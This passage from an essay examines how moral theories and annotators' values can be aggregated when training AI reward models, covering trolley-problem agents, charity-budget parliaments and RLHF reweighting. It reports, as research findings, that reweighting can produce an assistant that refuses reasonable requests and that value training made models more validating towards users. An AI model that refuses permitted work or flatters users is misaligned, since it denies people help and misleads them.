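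The choice of rule mattered less in some domains than in others. People disagreed about which way to decide in trolley problems and in comparisons of models' answers. When they allocated kidneys or food donations, they mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. These estimates are ambiguous because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that appears strong may only be consistent.

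### Trolleys and stolen insulin

Simulations can also test what happens when a machine faces several decisions in a row. In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which the agent can divert a runaway trolley from *X* people to one bystander. A utilitarian theory counted every harm, while a duty-based one counted only harms the agent caused.

One of their two methods, Nash voting, is named after John Nash, as is the Nash product, but the two are otherwise unrelated. Each theory gets a limited supply of votes to use for or against actions over an episode. The voting is trained towards an equilibrium, where no theory could do better by voting differently. The other method, variance voting, uses the theories' normalised scores as votes.

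With one trolley problem per episode, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track. Saving votes had no benefit, so each theory spent its whole budget. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed, the theories saved some votes if the stakes in the first were low. As with Jenny's two choices, stakes can influence a bargain only if there is something else to trade.

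Variance voting responded to the number of people even in a single problem, because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent met. A dilemma with many people on the track therefore counted for more than one with few. Normalising within each choice between two options would have removed this difference in stakes.

Their second environment offered a compromise:

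| Theory | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never selected the middle option. Variance voting selected it when the credences were fairly close, and more often as *X* grew. When the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, Nash voting sometimes selected the middle option too, which suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible for the lack of compromise.

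Variance voting did worse when the agent could also trigger a disaster, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one. The agent never chose the disaster, but having the option made it divert the trolley less often, for the same reason the rat study changed Abdullah's decision. If we normalise within a single choice with ten people on the track, adding the disaster raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 50% to about 77%. The added option didn't affect Nash voting in this test. Ecoffet and Lehman didn't recommend either method over the other.

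The experiment in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* ranks theories instead of giving them credences. Hal has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery, which is 200 minutes away. He can wait, or take some from his neighbour Carla, who may then die. For each possible outcome, a plan is open to criticism in hindsight if another plan could have turned out better on some theory and also had better prospects on that theory from the start. A higher-ranked theory can block the criticism. The planner adds up these criticisms, weighted by the probability of the outcomes, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

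| Ranking of theories | Plan | Hal's expected score | Carla's expected score | Total criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | −8.9 | −1.1 | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | −8.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | −10.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | −8.9 | −1.1 | 0.237 |

Adding the ban increased the criticism but didn't change the plan. When the rule instead allowed stealing with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could.

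A total criticism score of zero can be misleading. Putting Carla first removes all criticism of letting Hal wait, because the slightest risk to her takes priority over any benefit to him. Under MEC, considering only these two plans, Hal gains about 1.28 points from stealing and Carla loses about 1.10. The planner would choose to wait only if the theory about Carla's welfare had more than about 54% of the credence. The criticism score also shows only that another plan was better, not by how much, so it discards much of the information about stakes the planner has calculated.

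### Dividing a charity budget

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users apply several methods to the same charitable budget. The research organisation describes each worldview by how much weight it gives to features of a project, such as which species benefit, whether the beneficiaries are alive now and how risky the project is. It describes 19 hypothetical projects by the same features and by their scale, meaning how much good they would do if they succeeded. Combining these descriptions gives each worldview's score for each project.

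In one example, Rethink Priorities modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They divided money between nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes:

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| MFT | Preventing global catastrophes |
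| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture from all three areas |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Here the choice of method changes the result greatly, unlike in the hospital case with the audited weights. No worldview dominates the parliament the way information dominates those weights, and there is no project that nearly everyone ranks first or second. Money can also be divided, so methods that favour compromise can give something to almost every worldview.

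The result also depends on estimates of what each project would achieve. In a parliament with the same number of delegates for each worldview, a project to raise public awareness of existential threats did badly. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the project's scale by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. The Nash product ignores the overall scale of a theory's scores, but multiplying one project's score changes how it compares with the others, so bargaining doesn't protect against a bad estimate of what a project would achieve.

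Rethink Priorities found it hard to agree even on the default numbers, and warns that duty-based views may not fit a model built on degrees of value. Its *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* avoids some factual uncertainty by assuming that all projects have roughly the same scale. Six worldviews, including a utilitarian one and a libertarian one that puts autonomy first, have equal representation and divide money for infectious diseases. MEC gives just over half to vaccine projects, while maximin moves money towards antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favour. If the parliament can fund only one project, Borda and ranked-choice voting both select vaccine outreach. Adding more utilitarians shifts more money towards vaccines, though perhaps less than expected.

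## Whether aggregation can correct a skewed dataset

In the hospital case, most aggregation methods favoured telling the sister everything once the weights came from the audited shares. A developer who dislikes that result could look for better weights or better data, depending on what is wrong with the dataset.

### Coverage, weights and labels

Suppose a reward model favours telling the sister, and the developer thinks this is a mistake. One possible explanation is low coverage, meaning that hardly any training examples involve medical confidentiality, so the model extrapolates its rewards for this request from examples about other subjects.

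Another explanation is that the annotators gave too little weight to privacy when it conflicted with providing information. This could happen even if the dataset contained thousands of such examples and the annotators could tell which answers protected a patient's privacy.

The labels may also be biased or unstable. The annotators may have preferred the full answer because it was longer, or they might have chosen the other one a day later.

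Aggregation can correct wrong trade-off weights, but not low coverage or bad labels. An aggregation method takes scores and returns a ranking. If nobody has judged any answers to requests like the sister's, there is little evidence for the rights scores, yet every method that includes rights needs them. The reward model will still produce a score, and the method will use it like any other. Adjusting the weights to the situation, as Szabo and Modgil do with credences, changes how much a score counts but not whether it is correct. Replacing the Borda count, which standard training approximates, with another voting rule only recombines judgements the annotators have already made.

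Aggregation also leaves bad labels uncorrected. In the hospital table, the partial answer won under six of the seven methods when the values had equal weights. If the annotators' liking for long answers raises the full answer's rights score from 0 to 8, the full answer wins under MEC, Borda, variance normalisation, the weighted median and the Nash product. Maximin still selects the partial answer, but only because the full answer's welfare score of 5 happens to be lower than any of the partial answer's scores.

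Averaging several people's judgements of the same answer reduces random error, but it doesn't remove errors that people share. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the errors of inconsistent annotators mostly didn't cancel out.

To correct a trade-off weight by aggregation, a developer needs a separate score for each value, because a single reward of 7 doesn't show how much came from information and how much from privacy. The new weights have to come from outside the data, because weights estimated from the annotators' choices would reflect the same trade-offs that need correcting. The scores also need a common scale or, for a bargaining method, a disagreement point.

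### Giving every category an equal share

The usual response to a skewed dataset is to reweight it, so that rare examples count for more in training. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, states that reweighting "can directly address representational imbalances". For example, Obi and colleagues labelled 6,501 texts by hand, using seven categories. To give each category an equal share of 6,501 / 7, or about 929 texts, each text would need a weight of 929 divided by the number of texts in its category.

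| Category | Texts | Weight of each text |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 0.39 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 0.46 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 1.50 |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 1.88 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 2.35 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 2.41 |
| Justice and rights | 203 | 4.57 |

Each text about rights now counts about 4.6 times, but there are still only 203 of them. If none of them involves a patient's relatives, the weighting does not add such a case. A mislabelled text about rights also does 4.6 times as much damage as before, and nearly twelve times as much as a mislabelled text about information seeking.

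Uneven weights make estimates less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted texts that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{49}{\frac{1}{2403} + \frac{1}{1999} + \dots + \frac{1}{203}} \approx 3{,}360$$

Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample by nearly half. It doesn't make the estimate for rights any more precise, because all 203 texts in that category have equal weight and its effective sample is still 203.

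Reweighting also might not favour rights at all. If privacy is preferred to information in 75% of their comparisons, it is still preferred in 75% when each comparison counts 4.6 times, so the best-fitting gap in reward between them stays the same.

Existing preference data may not favour privacy. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and had a language model list the values that each answer expressed. In 6,425 pairs, exactly one of the two answers expressed privacy, and the datasets' original judges, some of them language models, had preferred that answer in 3,173 (49%). For justice, the figure was 1,859 of 3,590 (52%). The value labels are imperfect (at least one of three people confirmed them in 77% of the privacy examples they checked), and the judges may have been right to reject the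 answer expressing privacy in some pairs. Still, because the preferences are split almost evenly, giving these pairs more weight would do little to favour either value.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove something similar for their model of RLHF. If every annotator has equal weight on every question, and the reward model can match the resulting shares of choices exactly, then how often each question appears in training doesn't change what the model learns about it. Real reward models can't match every share exactly, so giving some questions more weight makes the model fit those questions more closely and others less closely. This is useful if errors about rights are more serious than errors about trivia, but it also means the model reproduces the annotators' trade-offs on the heavily weighted questions more closely, including the bad ones.

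Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers who know which annotator made each judgement can reweight the annotators to match any weighted average of their preferences. The gap in reward between two answers must still lie between the smallest and largest gaps that individual annotators would give, so if all the annotators would tell the sister, no set of weights will make the assistant ask her brother first.

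### Reweighting by measured effect

Equal shares give every text about rights the same boost, whether or not it teaches anything useful. A developer could instead work out what each example does. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the effect on total welfare of giving slightly more weight to one annotator's answer to one question. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{effect} = \left(p_{\text{annotator}} - p_{\text{model}}\right) \times s$$

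Here each *p* is the probability of preferring the first of two answers, and *s* is how much welfare would rise if training pushed the model towards that answer.

Suppose an assistant must decide whether to ask the brother before telling his sister anything. One annotator favours asking with a probability of 0.9, another with a probability of 0.1, and the trained model with a probability of 0.5. If *s* is 2, the effects are +0.8 and −0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training makes these effects average zero across the training data, as they do here. The best possible weighting, however, would make each individual effect zero. In this example, the developer could raise welfare by moving weight to the annotator who favours asking.

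But *s* depends on how much each person's welfare counts. If the sister's interests had enough weight, *s* would be negative, and the developer should move weight the other way. The formula converts target weights for people into training weights for examples, but it can't determine what the target weights should be.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted training pairs by their measured effect to make a reward model less biased towards long and heavily formatted answers. This bias starts in the labels, since people choose the longer answer 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 74,508 pairs and estimated how extra weight on each pair would change its errors on a benchmark with known correct answers. In the benchmark's easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one.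 In the hard comparisons it is the other way round, and in the normal ones the styles match. They then retrained the model, with weights chosen to make it worse at easy comparisons and better at hard ones:

| Comparisons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The large gain on hard comparisons almost equals the loss on easy ones. When the styles matched, the model became slightly worse at telling right responses from wrong ones. So the reweighting changed the trade-off weight between style and content without improving the model's judgement of content. On coding questions with matched styles, its accuracy was 52% before reweighting and 53% after, where guessing would give 50%.

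Wang and colleagues reduced the effect of a bias in the labels without collecting new pairs, but they gave about 5.3% of the existing pairs negative weights. They implemented these weights by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, which amounts to relabelling those pairs. They also used a benchmark that supplied correct answers from outside the dataset. No comparable benchmark exists for the sister's request, because people disagree about the correct answer.

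The method had a serious side effect. The benchmark includes requests that mention something dangerous but that a model should answer. On the easy comparisons for these requests, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation by experiment. The new weights had weakened the preference for long answers, but also the preference for answering over refusing. The developer of the hospital assistant could likewise try to make it less wordy and end up with an assistant that refuses reasonable requests.

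### Protecting a small group

Reweighting usually leaves a single reward model for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) contains an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward, and proposes fitting one reward model for each group of annotators instead. The language model π then learns to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

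Here *r<sub>u</sub>* is the reward for group *u*, and the last term penalizes moving far from the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. This is maximin, applied to groups of people instead of moral theories. A group's size doesn't affect its influence, so a minority that cares about privacy could have as much say as the majority.

Maximin between groups, like maximin between theories, needs a shared zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Someone has to set the zero for each group, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, and that choice works much like a disagreement point in bargaining.

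The group's size still matters for learning what it wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this with simulated judges of short film reviews. The majority wanted brief reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also gave some weight to brevity. They compared MaxMin-RLHF with their own method, which learns features of the reviews from everyone's data and uses each group's data to learn how much that group cares about each feature. The table shows the minority's average score:

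| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

When Mukherjee and colleagues gave the maximin rule the groups' true preferences, the minority scored 0.808. The rule was the same throughout, so the minority's lower score with learned reward models came from what those models had failed to learn. In this direct test, a fairer aggregation rule did not make up for missing data.

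Sharing data between groups helped here because both groups liked brevity. A model can learn a minority's preferences from the majority's data only where the two groups agree. In a second test, with school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the minority wanted long step-by-step explanations and the majority wanted short answers. SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority supplied up to 10% of the data, but worse at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own.

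Based on controlled data with fixed groups, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also recommends keeping groups' preferences separate while fitting rewards. But groups of people aren't the same as values. Patients and their relatives both care about privacy and information, so protecting the worst-off group doesn't settle how much either value should count.

### A separate reward for each value

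A more direct way to control trade-off weights is to fit a reward model for each value. Annotators would say which answer is more informative, which is better for everyone's welfare and which better respects the brother's rights. The developer would then combine the three rewards:

$$r = w_I r_I + w_W r_W + w_R r_R$$

This arrangement lets the developer change the weight on rights without collecting new judgements. PKU-SafeRLHF comes close to this for two values, because it has separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

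The scale of Bradley–Terry rewards reflects how consistently annotators agree, so with equal weights, values that are easy to recognise would count for more than values that are hard to judge. Normalising each reward would remove that difference but bring back the problem of choosing which answers to normalise over.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the weights as well as the rewards. In their method, each person says which of two behaviours better serves a particular value, and which one they prefer overall. The method uses the first answers to estimate a reward for each value, which everyone shares, and the second to estimate the weights. It also groups people with similar weights.

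The tests used simulated people. In one environment, 15 of them judged how a firefighter should balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The learned weights matched each person's preferences on 96.8% of comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. In a driving environment with 28 simulated people and three values (reaching the destination, safety and comfort), the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. These results are encouraging, but the two most similar groups in the firefighter test disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, so assigning someone to the wrong one of those two would have lowered agreement only slightly.

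The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field with such a consensus. Doctors may have one, but it looks doubtful that the public does. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that some people who ask for truthfulness want claims with sources, some want expert opinion and some want unpopular views. If annotators differ in the same way over "privacy", the estimated weights will partly reflect how they define it.

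Even perfect estimates would only describe how much each group cares about each value. A developer who wants one assistant for everybody would still have to choose a method for combining the groups' priorities, such as MEC or maximin.

### Learning trade-offs from a few examples

This may seem too pessimistic about rare values. A language model trains on a great deal of text about medical confidentiality before it trains on any preference data. Perhaps a flexible reward model needs only a few examples to learn how people weigh privacy against information, and can apply this to unlabelled cases.

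The experiments by Arora and colleagues seem to support this. They trained eight open language models on one value at a time, using pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it. Coverage clearly wasn't the main factor in how often the models then expressed a value. Those trained on justice, which had 3,590 pairs, expressed it in about 50% of their answers, while those trained on curiosity, which had 15,758, expressed it in only 14%.

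But the training may not have mattered much either. Those figures come from models that were also instructed to express the value. In models already trained to follow instructions, training on a value without the instruction raised its average frequency only from about 3% to 4%, whereas the instruction without the training raised it to between 16% and 54%. The test requests were also about political issues, where justice comes up naturally, and the models could apparently already discuss justice. A model that expresses a value may also still give it the wrong weight when it conflicts with another.

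Learning a trade-off between values requires examples where they conflict. Buyl and colleagues found that principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in the safety data they examined. If each of the 203 texts about rights stood for one comparison, and conflicts were equally common among them, there would be about 35 conflicts. That is enough to estimate how often rights take priority to within about 17 percentage points either way. An estimate to within 5 points would require about 385 conflicts.

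Thirty or forty conflicts might be enough to learn a single weight that applies everywhere. But with ten kinds of situation, there would be only three or four conflicts in each, far too few to learn that privacy matters more for a diagnosis than for a shoe size, more when the patient has asked for secrecy, and less when he is unconscious and his sister has to decide on his treatment.

The objection is partly right. A flexible model can fill these gaps from its earlier training, and may do so well for familiar cases. But the trade-offs then come from the base model rather than the annotators, and Christian's comparison of reward models suggests that different base models would fill the gaps differently. The preference data can't show whether a model has filled them correctly. To check this, the developer needs test cases about privacy with answers that people have thought about carefully,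 and writing those takes most of the effort that collecting new training cases would.

### New cases and their side effects

The only real remedy for low coverage is to add new cases, which are most informative when they differ from existing ones in a single respect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this approach against biases such as a preference for jargon or vagueness. It takes pairs where neither answer has the unwanted feature, rewrites the rejected answer to include it, and trains the reward model to rank that version lower. This reduced the reward models' bias toward all five features tested.

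A developer could apply the same design to the hospital case by writing versions of the sister's request in which her brother has or hasn't consented, is or isn't in danger, and does or doesn't depend on her care. Annotators' choices would then show which facts change the balance between privacy and information, and by how much. The new labels in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were uncontroversial because hardly anyone defends vagueness, but in the hospital case someone has to decide the right answer when the brother is in danger and has refused consent.

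More training on one value can also change others. When Arora and colleagues trained models on justice, the models also expressed more fairness and equality, as one would hope. But training on any of the 15 values, even violence and deception, made the models' language more empathetic and validating towards users. Training on privacy made models refuse more harmful requests, while training on creativity reduced refusals, and by more than training on violence or deception did. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes.

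These models had both the training and the instruction, so some of the side effects may come from the instruction. The test of refusals also used only harmful requests, so we don't know whether the models trained on privacy refused harmless ones more often too. Measuring many values after changing the weight of one is a sensible precaution, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't predict the side effects from the descriptions of the values alone.

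### Asking people for the weights

If the weights have to come from outside the dataset, people's own statements are the obvious source. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* uses open-ended answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and every other value in fewer than a quarter.

Using these percentages as weights would be a mistake, because they measure which values came to mind, and people may not think to mention a value they take for granted. Someone who doesn't mention medical privacy may still consider it important. Weighting values by how often people mention them would repeat the error of treating a value's coverage in a dataset as its importance. The counts are also uncertain, because the two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale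 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ratings of importance aren't much better. If a respondent says that privacy is twice as important as information, it isn't clear how much of each she has in mind. Keeping someone's whole medical history private is surely worth more than knowing the hospital's visiting hours, but keeping his shoe size private is worth less than a warning that he is dangerously ill.

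Researchers would do better to ask for an exchange rate between values in a specific case. In the hospital table, the full answer is 4 points ahead of the partial one on information and 7 points behind on rights. Leaving welfare aside, a researcher could make the information in the full answer more and more useful until the respondent finds the two answers equally good. If that takes a 14-point lead on information, a point of rights counts twice as much as a point of information for her. In practice, the researcher would describe consequences rather than points, and would repeat the question in different words, since people who contradict themselves about greetings will probably do so here too.

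Many respondents to the survey distinguished between what an AI model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. A single weight for each value can't represent that distinction. Who is asking also matters, since the sister can't waive her brother's privacy by saying she doesn't mind.

### Who may set the target weights

Every one of these remedies needs something that the preference data don't contain, and what it needs is usually a moral judgement:

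| Remedy | What it can change | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | How closely the model fits rare topics | A list of categories |
| Reweighting by measured effect | Trade-off weights and some label bias | Welfare weights or correct answers |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Trade-offs between groups | The groups and a zero for each reward |
| A reward for each value | Trade-off weights | Labels for each value, a scale and weights |
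| Value-system learning | Estimates of each group's weights | Agreed meanings and a way to combine groups |
| New cases | Coverage | The right answers in hard cases |
| Asking for weights | Trade-off weights | A choice of whom to ask |

Equal shares depend on how the categories were drawn up, so they aren't neutral. If Obi and colleagues had put duty and rights in one category, there would be six categories, and each text about rights would count 1.3 times instead of 4.6. If they had divided information seeking into medical and other questions, it would get two shares out of eight. Equal shares also imply that civility should have as much influence as justice, which few people would accept if asked directly.

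Leaving the data alone also weights some values over others. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already sets weights through who enters the pool of annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when those annotators are unrepresentative contractors, the result reflects an implicit aggregation rule and "not society's preferences". Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that their approach makes such choices explicit and open to challenge, but they treat who should make them as a governance question and don't try to answer it.

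Developers have the technical knowledge but also a commercial interest in assistants that please the person asking, here the sister. Users are also biased towards her, since the brother isn't a user. A representative survey of the public would include people like him, but most respondents would be healthy and might not think hard about what it's like to have an illness they want to hide.

Some values should probably not be given a weight at all. Medical confidentiality is already a legal duty in many countries, and a hospital's AI assistant should follow the law whatever the average annotator prefers. A minimum score for rights, like the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, would represent such a duty better than a larger weight. Above that minimum, developers have more room to use surveys and compromise, and the people whose records are at stake have a stronger claim to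 take part than the contractors who labelled the data. They would also need to know what the developer decided. At present, a patient who objected to the weight given to his privacy would have trouble finding out what it was, because nobody writes it down when training a standard reward model.
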